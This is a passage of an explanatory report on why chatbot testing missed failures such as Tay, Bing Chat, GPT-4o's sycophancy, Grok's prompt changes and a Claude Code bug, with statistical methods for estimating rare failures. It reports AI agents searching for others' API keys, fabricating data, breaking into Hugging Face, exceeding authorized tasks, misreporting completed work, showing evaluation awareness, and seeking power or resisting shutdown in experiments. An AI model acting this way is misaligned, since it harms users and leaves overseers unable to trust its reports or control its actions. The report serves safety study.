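The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions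 left idle for more than an hour, a condition that an automated test is unlikely to include unless its author thinks of it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. After the complaints, staff ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. InfoQ (2026) concluded that the original tests had been too narrow to detect a drop of that size.

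Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations after every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more employees use the exact public version. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it will also use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the company considers it safe.

### Checks on the finished product

One useful check is to have a program record the exact text that the software sends to the model and compare it with what staff have approved. This doesn't require anyone to judge the chatbot's answers. On July 7, it would have revealed eleven instructions that did not belong in Grok's prompt. It could also have caught the unauthorized line in May, if the person who added it could not edit the approved copy. In Claude Code, it would have shown the missing reasoning, but only if someone had included an idle session.

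That comparison could not have caught the rock and surname answers, because the software had assembled the text as its designers intended. It also would not have caught Claude Code's length limit, which staff had approved. To catch these problems, the developer has to look at what the product does.

Rerunning behavioral tests after every prompt or code change would probably have exposed both of Grok's main failures. A dozen questions about cooking and football might have revealed that Grok kept bringing up South Africa, and a few threads containing hate speech would have tested the restored instructions. xAI did simulate the July 8 threads after the failure to check its repair. It could have kept a similar set of tests after Tay's failure, or at least after Grok's own failure in May. A full set of evaluations may take days, much longer than editing a prompt. Staff are more likely to keep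 using a short test when they are busy if it runs automatically on every change, and the longer set can be reserved for larger updates. However, a short set can also give false reassurance, as Anthropic's experience with the length limit shows.

Products that search the web need tests with search turned on. Because the web changes, two runs of the same test may give different results even if the product has not changed. Developers can compare versions fairly by testing them on saved copies of pages, but pages saved on July 7 would not have contained the MechaHitler meme, so developers need some tests on the live web as well. They can also plant a satirical article or a hateful post among the saved results and see how the model responds.

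Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage from problems that testing missed. If xAI had used the new code for one reply in a hundred, Grok would still have embarrassed the company, but in far fewer posts, and staff could have compared those replies with ones from the old code. A staged release works only if someone is monitoring it and has the authority to stop it quickly. It also doesn't reveal the failures that attention-seekers will find. Google had tried AI Overviews on part of its search traffic before the public began hunting for silly answers.

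A gradual release might also have missed the surname answer, because the answer depended on what was on the web that day. If the meme had spread a month after the launch, Grok 4 could have started giving the answer without any change by xAI. Someone would have had to keep asking the released chatbot its surname to notice.

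## What kinds of novelty testing missed

Grok 4's surname answer was unusual because it depended on a meme that was only days old. Most of the failures so far involved things that were new to the testers but already common in the world. The table below compares the releases, using four labels for how a behavior was missed: "untested" (no test covered it), "too rare" (the tests were too small), "overruled" (the developer released the product despite a warning), and "later change" (something changed after testing).

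| Release | What was new to the testers | How testing missed it | When users noticed | Whether anyone had seen it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Hostile users who shared a trick that worked | Untested | On the first day | Unknown |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | People arguing and socializing with a search engine, sometimes at length | Untested, possibly overruled | Within about five days | Probably, a user in India eleven weeks before |
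| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Silly questions, and jokes on web pages | Untested or too rare | Within days | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Several training changes combined | Overruled, with no test for sycophancy | Within three days | Yes, OpenAI's own testers |
| Grok, May 2025 | A line added to the system prompt without review | Later change | The same day | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code update, in threads containing hate speech | Later change | Within a day | Milder replies two days before |
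| Grok 4, July 2025 | A meme about Grok's previous failure | Later change, on the web | Within four days | No, the meme was new |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | Later change | Over several weeks | Not as far as Anthropic has said |

### Ordinary behavior that the tests left out

Most of these faults were exposed by habits that were common long before chatbots. People argue with a search engine that gets the year wrong, copy a prank that worked for someone else, post jokes that look like advice, hope to hear that their business idea is good, and go to lunch in the middle of a task. Even when a developer's own change caused the fault, as with GPT-4o and Claude Code, it usually took a familiar habit to expose it. The clearest exception is Grok's fixation on South Africa in May 2025, which appeared even when users asked about something else.

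This makes the failures sound easier to predict than they were. Most behavior looks ordinary once someone has described it, but testers can't try every ordinary habit with every feature and subject. Just 200 habits, 20 features and 50 subjects make 200,000 combinations. Microsoft's staff surely knew that people argue, but they had no particular reason to try an argument about a film's release date.

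Testers did not need that exact argument to provoke the abuse, though, and a few arguments about almost anything might have been enough. Gupta's quarrel with the chatbot in India was about a robot named Sophia, and if her transcript is genuine, the chatbot responded with much the same kind of abuse.

Some of the failures also took only a small number of people to find. Bing Chat was still admitting people from a waiting list when it insulted the *Avatar* user. A few OpenAI employees sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update before its release, and one Twitter user found Tay's repeat function by chance. The quick public reaction to the GPT-4o update is weaker evidence of this, because even a fairly rare fault would have turned up quickly among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

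Early users are disproportionately journalists, enthusiasts and people hoping for a funny screenshot. A thousand of them may find more unexpected behavior in a week than a hundred thousand people asking for recipes.

Someone had probably seen the behavior of both Bing Chat and the updated GPT-4o before release, but the warnings had no effect. A tester may also have objected in any of the cases marked "unknown" in the table, since those entries depend on what companies have chosen to publish.

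Rarity appears only once in the table, as one possible explanation for AI Overviews. That may be because rare faults seldom become widely known. A fault in one reply per million leads to scattered complaints from unconnected users, which newspapers seldom cover prominently.

### Searching conversations for unhappy users

A company can look for less obvious failures in its own logs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with past ChatGPT conversations, using only those from people whose settings allowed it. "Misalignment" here means behavior that did not serve the user or that broke OpenAI's rules. The method relies on the idea that people react when a chatbot lets them down, sometimes without realizing it. They might complain, repeat a question, or sound more discouraged as the conversation goes on.

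OpenAI used its own reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it, and quote the evidence. The models then grouped similar problems to find patterns. They were not given a list of faults, so they could in principle find one that no test writer had imagined. OpenAI did not use the users' mood as a training target. Doing so would have risked repeating its mistake with thumbs-up ratings.

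Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicenter was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and described a different earthquake. When the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. Bing Chat had similarly insisted on the wrong year, but it had also insulted the user.

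Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Someone else made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that removed entire rows. A tester reading the code might have found nothing wrong, because the misunderstanding became clear only after the user ran it and lost the data. In a fourth conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same question about whether to continue, though each reply could have passed a test on its own.

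None of these conversations involved a hostile crowd or a viral meme. They support the view that ordinary use produces most of the surprises, and they were not selected for their interest to journalists. But Sheahan chose them to illustrate a range of problems and does not say how common each one was.

The doubling is also hard to interpret because Sheahan doesn't give the number of conversations compared or the rate of breaches in either group. The rates could be 1 and 2 percent, or 20 and 40 percent. The users' anger may have influenced the judges, since a reply looks worse when the next message is a complaint about it. OpenAI could check this by having other judges assess the same replies with the users' reactions removed.

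OpenAI compared its judges with human experts. GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. However, the test set contained a larger share of bad conversations than ordinary traffic does, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they are in practice. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. About 95 percent of its flags will be correct if half of all conversations are bad, but only about 15 percent will be if one in a hundred is bad.

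OpenAI also tested whether the judges could detect known differences between its models. The judges rated GPT-5 as making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but being less colloquial, which matched users' reports. This is reassuring, but confirming a known difference is easier than discovering an unknown one. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work, because OpenAI supplied the conversations, the rules and the judges.

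The method would probably have flagged Gupta's conversation, since it does not depend on a user complaining to the right department. In 2022, though, Microsoft would have needed people to read the conversations. Sheahan thinks even o1, released about a year before the study, was not capable enough for this work.

The method would have been much less useful for testing the GPT-4o update, because its search begins with people who become unhappier, and flattery usually makes people happier, at least for a while. A user whom ChatGPT praised for stopping his medication might have ended the conversation happier, so the judges would have had no reason to examine it.

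Harm to other people is also easy to miss. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges noticed ChatGPT polishing a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. They noticed it only because the sender's pleas sounded distressed.

### What public records leave out

The public record of failures is even more selective. People outside the company normally hear of a fault only if it gets past the tests and someone notices it after release. Faults that testers fix before launch rarely become public, so how well testing usually works cannot be judged from case reports.

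Suppose one developer's new chatbot has 100 serious faults and testers find 95 of them, while another developer's chatbot has ten and testers find five. The public sees five failures from each chatbot, although testing caught 95 percent of the first one's faults and only half of the second's.

Incident databases have the same limitation because they depend mainly on what people publish. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, lists Tay as one incident with 28 reports, including Microsoft's apology. That number measures how much people wrote about Tay, not how much harm it did. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies news articles about AI as incidents or hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers laboratory research in which OpenAI found harmful tendencies in models and developed ways to correct them. The number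 of such entries depends partly on how much is published about AI, so it is an unreliable measure of whether chatbots are becoming safer.

Companies' own disclosures can also create misleading trends. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving, mostly while acting as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code for other people's API keys, which work like passwords for online services. When the model still could not get the earnings data it was looking for, it made the data up. The six incidents became public on one day because OpenAI had changed its reporting policy, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump that did not reflect a change in the models.

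Late reports also make the most recent months look safer than they were. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed the six behaviors in the last six months, but the earliest incident took place in October 2025, and OpenAI may not have discovered it until long afterward. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

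OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organizations, will take longer. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled about publishing it. These rules should reduce the delay, but they will not produce a failure rate. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

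### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI did stop a release because of testing. On September 28, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

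GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in some ways, as the GPT-4o update had. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. With the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI had let good results outweigh its testers' unease. This time some test results were bad too, since the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Jain's published remarks did not identify the evaluations.

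OpenAI was also under far more pressure than in 2025. During a test in July 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same two scores might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

The break-in also led OpenAI to build a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time when running without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. It is unclear whether this was one of the evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, but OpenAI already knew by then that models could exceed their authority. The shelving is therefore good evidence that tests can stop a release over a problem the developer already knows about, but much weaker evidence that they can find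 a new one.

GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so nobody can know what it would have done in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether withholding it prevented a disaster or whether the concern was a false alarm.

They also cannot tell how unusual the decision was. The Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Seven weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had said that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory publicly known to have slowed work on a model, GPT-6 Astra, specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Other cases may have gone unannounced, because a company has little reason to say it has dropped a model nobody was expecting, whereas people were already waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra.

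Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the shelving. OpenAI found that this model and a smaller one released with it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to safety findings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

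Jain had cited poor communication about completed work as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related fault. The fault may have been milder in the new model, but the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its good test results harder to trust.

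## Why small tests miss rare behavior

The behaviors that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were common enough to appear in its internal tests. A rarer fault may not appear in a test, even if the tester asks the right questions. The chance of missing it depends on how rare the fault is and how large the test is.

### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a chatbot goes wrong in a fraction *p* of conversations, so that each one goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, then all *n* conversations in a test go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester therefore sees the fault at least once with probability

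1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 9.5 percent chance of including an example. After release, a million conversations would contain about 100 examples. The developer would need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The same formula can be used to estimate how high the failure rate could be if a test of *n* conversations produces no failures. Statisticians often set the limit at the rate *p* that would give a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about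 3/*n*.

By this rule, a test of 10,000 replies with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, that rate would mean 750,000 bad replies a day. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the test is too small to show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million replies with no failures, and a person or program would have to check each one.

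The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have, which is not true of most test sets. A thousand prompts that reword the same 20 questions provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Even a million polite conversations would not have shown how Tay would respond to users from 4chan.

### Choosing where to look

Many faults are common in one kind of conversation and almost absent from the rest. If 1 percent of a chatbot's sessions run long, 10 percent of those go wrong, and short sessions never do, then one session in 1,000 goes wrong overall. A tester who samples 1,000 sessions at random has about a 37 percent chance of missing the fault (0.999^1000), while one who deliberately holds 50 long sessions has only about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50).

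Testers would need about 5,300 random sessions to match that result. Even if a long session takes 20 times as much work as an average one, the 50 long sessions take no more work than the 1,000 random ones and are far more likely to expose the fault.

But testers will choose long sessions only if they suspect that length matters. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Microsoft did not suspect this about Bing Chat. If the failures had instead occurred in sessions that users left idle, like the bug in Claude Code, 50 long sessions would have been no more likely to reveal them than 50 random ones, which have about a 5 percent chance of including a one-in-1,000 fault.

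Deliberate searching also makes it harder to estimate how common a fault is. The tester in the example would see about five failures in 50 long sessions, and could work out the overall rate of one in 1,000 only by knowing that 1 percent of real sessions run that long. Most red teams don't know how often real users send prompts like the ones they invent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of automated red teaming, which can show how a model fails but not how probable the failure is with a given mix of prompts.

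### Learning from answers that were fine

Most tests record only whether an answer was bad. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, for learning from prompts that produced no bad answers. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that prompt shows a given behavior. A model might refuse one dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999 times in a million. An ordinary test would probably record a refusal for both, although the first request is a thousand times as likely to succeed.

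Testing one answer per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

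Jones and colleagues focused on the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, because much of the risk often comes from a few prompts. The highest probability usually rises as the set of prompts grows. A developer who knew how quickly it rose could test 1,000 prompts and predict the highest probability among 100,000.

Their forecast begins by converting each elicitation probability *q* into a score:

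ψ = −log(−log *q*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and look at the share of prompts, *S*, that score above each one. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Among *n* prompts, the highest score should be close to the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast:

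ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The last step is to turn the score back into a probability, with *q* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the highest score. The worst prompt in a test of 1,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 1 percent, and sampling one answer per prompt might well reveal no bad behavior. If this trend continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts would score about −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 19 percent.

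Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three distributions that the maximum of a large sample can approach under fairly general conditions. They had theoretical reasons to expect the Gumbel distribution but no proof that it applies to language models, so the evidence for the straight line is mainly experimental.

They used the line to forecast three kinds of risk:

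- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.
- The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 percent.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of *n* prompts once.

The detection formula also gives the aggregate risk, except that each prompt has its own probability. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is particularly dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

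### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each question to try to draw out the answer. They split the prompts into small test sets and much larger sets that represented public use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model of each, meaning the version before post-training.

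In one study, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts based on 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk among 90,000 prompts. Across all combinations of test sizes from 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72 percent were that close.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error that large would make little practical difference, but a developer could not always count on that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had a larger average error, a factor of about 250.

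The bell curve was also more likely to err in the dangerous direction. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, while the better Gumbel-tail method still did so 34 percent of the time.

The difference between the methods was larger for forecasts of how often a behavior occurs. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A small error in estimating the highest scores can cause a huge error in estimating how many prompts cross a threshold.

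In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, or a keyword in that sentence. They could calculate this directly, without generating thousands of answers. But a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways, so the probability of one sentence may be a poor guide to how likely the model is to give useful instructions.

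Researchers tested forecasts of worst-query risk in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In cases where no test prompt had more than a 50 percent chance of producing the keyword but a later prompt did, the forecasts predicted this 75 percent of the time.

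In another set of experiments, which did not involve attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was, under each system prompt, to choose answers in which it sought power, resisted shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50 percent, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, their forecast was off by 14 points and the bell curve by 18. These were multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently in an open conversation.

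The simulated deployments were also small compared with commercial ones, because Jones and colleagues needed to know the true answer to check each forecast. They expected the method to work at larger scales, but going from 90,000 prompts to billions means extrapolating far beyond the range they tested.

### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

Angell and colleagues addressed the weakness of the fixed sentence by seeking the probability of any harmful answer. Ordinary sampling needs a very large number of samples to measure this. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 samples have about a 5 percent chance of including one.

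Testers could hold 50 long sessions and then correct for how unusual long sessions are. Researchers used a similar method, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model answers harmful requests. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to produce counted as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

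The technique also worked for sycophancy on 20 leading but otherwise harmless questions. The saving was especially large there because sycophantic answers were rare. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers of commercial chatbots usually lack. Angell and colleagues applied it only to single replies, not long conversations, and only with models that did not reason before answering.

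The researchers also found that wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For the model Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, but the worst rewording had a 19 percent chance. A test writer who tries one wording may therefore learn little about how the model will answer the next user's version of the same question.

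Angell and colleagues then used some of the rewordings to forecast the worst-case risk among the others, and reported accurate predictions. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The test set contained 30 percent of the rewordings and the simulated deployment contained the other 70 percent, so the deployment was only a little more than twice as large as the test. The split was also random, so nearly every question must have had rewordings in both sets.

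Such estimates could still improve longer-range forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to measure individual rare events and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' method.

Eshra and colleagues tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers, which cost the developer money. They had no access to the models' internal workings. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, tries variations on them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each of three successive thresholds, the chance of passing all three is one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often extreme cases occurred.

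But the program made its prompts by stringing together random words and word fragments using another model's vocabulary, and few users write like that. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often the behavior would occur in public use.

### Forecasts for real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum made the most serious challenge to the Gumbel-tail method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They tried it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a further 2,050 prompts.

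This test was narrow. The models had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in the network), probably far fewer than the largest commercial models, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of a bad reply. But people had written the prompts for their own purposes, whereas in each of the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues, a single model wrote them all from one set of instructions. Those prompts were probably much more alike, which may explain why the earlier forecasts tended to be too high.

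Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay nearly straight far beyond the test scores, and the test must include the kinds of prompts that will produce the highest scores in use. If the test leaves out a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be much too low.

In one experiment on this problem, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimized attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has only about a 13 percent chance of including one of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually include at least one. The other prompts in the test gave little indication of how well the attacks would work.

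They proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained it on many simulated pairs of tests and deployments, penalizing it when the forecast from the test was wrong. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on, and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that altered the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, much as training GPT-4o on users' approval raised its ratings while making its answers worse.

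Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they did not study distribution shift. They assumed that test prompts and users' prompts came from the same source, and hoped that past conversations would often be representative of future ones. Developers can take test prompts from production traffic, but even a small remaining difference may matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

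The forecast also requires the developer to name the behavior in advance, because they can't calculate its probability without deciding which answers count as examples of it. OpenAI could have used the forecast to look for flattery in April 2025, since its written rules already discouraged sycophancy. Microsoft would have had to think of checking how often Bing Chat accused people of being bad users.

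### Estimating failures of an unseen kind

Good–Turing estimation, an older statistical method, addresses this second problem by estimating the probability that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen so far. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate is the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

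Suppose a test of 10,000 conversations includes 60 failures, seven of which are each the only one of their kind. Any one of these seven conversations, and no others, would have shown the tester a new kind of failure if it had come last. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is therefore about 7 in 10,000.

The developer can make this estimate without guessing what the new failure will be, but the estimate is uncertain because it depends on a handful of cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a general guarantee that gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way for a sample of 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. That margin is about 70 times the estimate. It is so wide partly because the guarantee has to hold however the failures are distributed.

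*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a tighter upper limit for developers deciding when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit is valid if the developer fixes the size of the test beforehand. A developer who instead checks the limit after every conversation, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop too early by chance. The paper's limit remains valid however often the developer checks it.

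A test of the method used records of people using AI programming tools, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. Showing that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 reliably labeled sessions. When a cheaper but less reliable program did most of the labeling, only 896 sessions needed reliable labels, but the test had to include 8,943 sessions in total. A developer of a public chatbot would presumably want a limit far below 10 percent, which the rule of three suggests would require far more sessions.

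*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea beyond situations missing from a sample to include those that appear too few times. This is useful because a developer who has seen a situation only once or twice still knows little about how the system handles it.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that test conversations are independent and come from the same mix as public conversations. Li and colleagues can relax the second condition if the developer knows exactly how the two mixes differ. For example, a tester who mostly holds long sessions can give each one less weight if she knows what share of public sessions are long. Before February 2023, Microsoft had no reliable way to know what share of users would argue with its search chatbot.

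The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. If all rude replies share one category, a threat doesn't count as a new kind of failure once the developer has seen an insult. Splitting rudeness into narrower categories will leave more kinds that appear only once, which will raise the estimate. Even when the estimate is very low, a failure serious enough to rule out release can remain unseen, because the estimate measures how likely the unseen kinds are and ignores how much harm they would do.

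Whoever judges the conversations must also be able to recognize kinds of failure nobody has described before. Users' ratings, for example, could not reveal GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

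## Laboratory experiments on long conversations and flattery

A developer who suspects a particular fault can set up the conditions that might cause it, change one thing at a time, and compare the results, rather than wait for the fault to turn up in a random sample. Researchers had tested for flattery this way well before April 2025, and they have since done the same for long conversations.

### Flattery tests before the GPT-4o update

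Eighteen months before OpenAI's update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, October 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways.

The researchers first asked each assistant to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem. Then they repeated the request, adding, for example, that the user really liked the poem or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the originals. The assistants consistently gave more positive comments when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, although the text was the same.

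In the second test, the researchers asked a factual question and challenged the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. In the third test, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, which lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the five assistants. In the last test, the researchers credited famous poems to the wrong poets, and the assistants often repeated the error even though each could name the right poet when asked.

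Sharma and colleagues published their code and prompts, so OpenAI could easily have run all four tests on the April update, but the update might not have failed them. The first test measures how much an assistant's comments change with the user's opinion, so a chatbot that calls every poem brilliant, whoever wrote it, could do well. ChatGPT praised the soggy cereal cafe idea even though the user had not claimed to like it. To catch this, a tester would have had to compare the new model's comments with the old model's.

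### Why training rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, where people had chosen the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percent, and people also favored truthful answers. Still, the finding was a public warning about signals like the user ratings that OpenAI later added to GPT-4o's training.

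Later research complicates the explanation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human preferences and concludes that they do not uniformly encourage flattery. People slightly preferred validating answers on average, but often in cases where the user was right.

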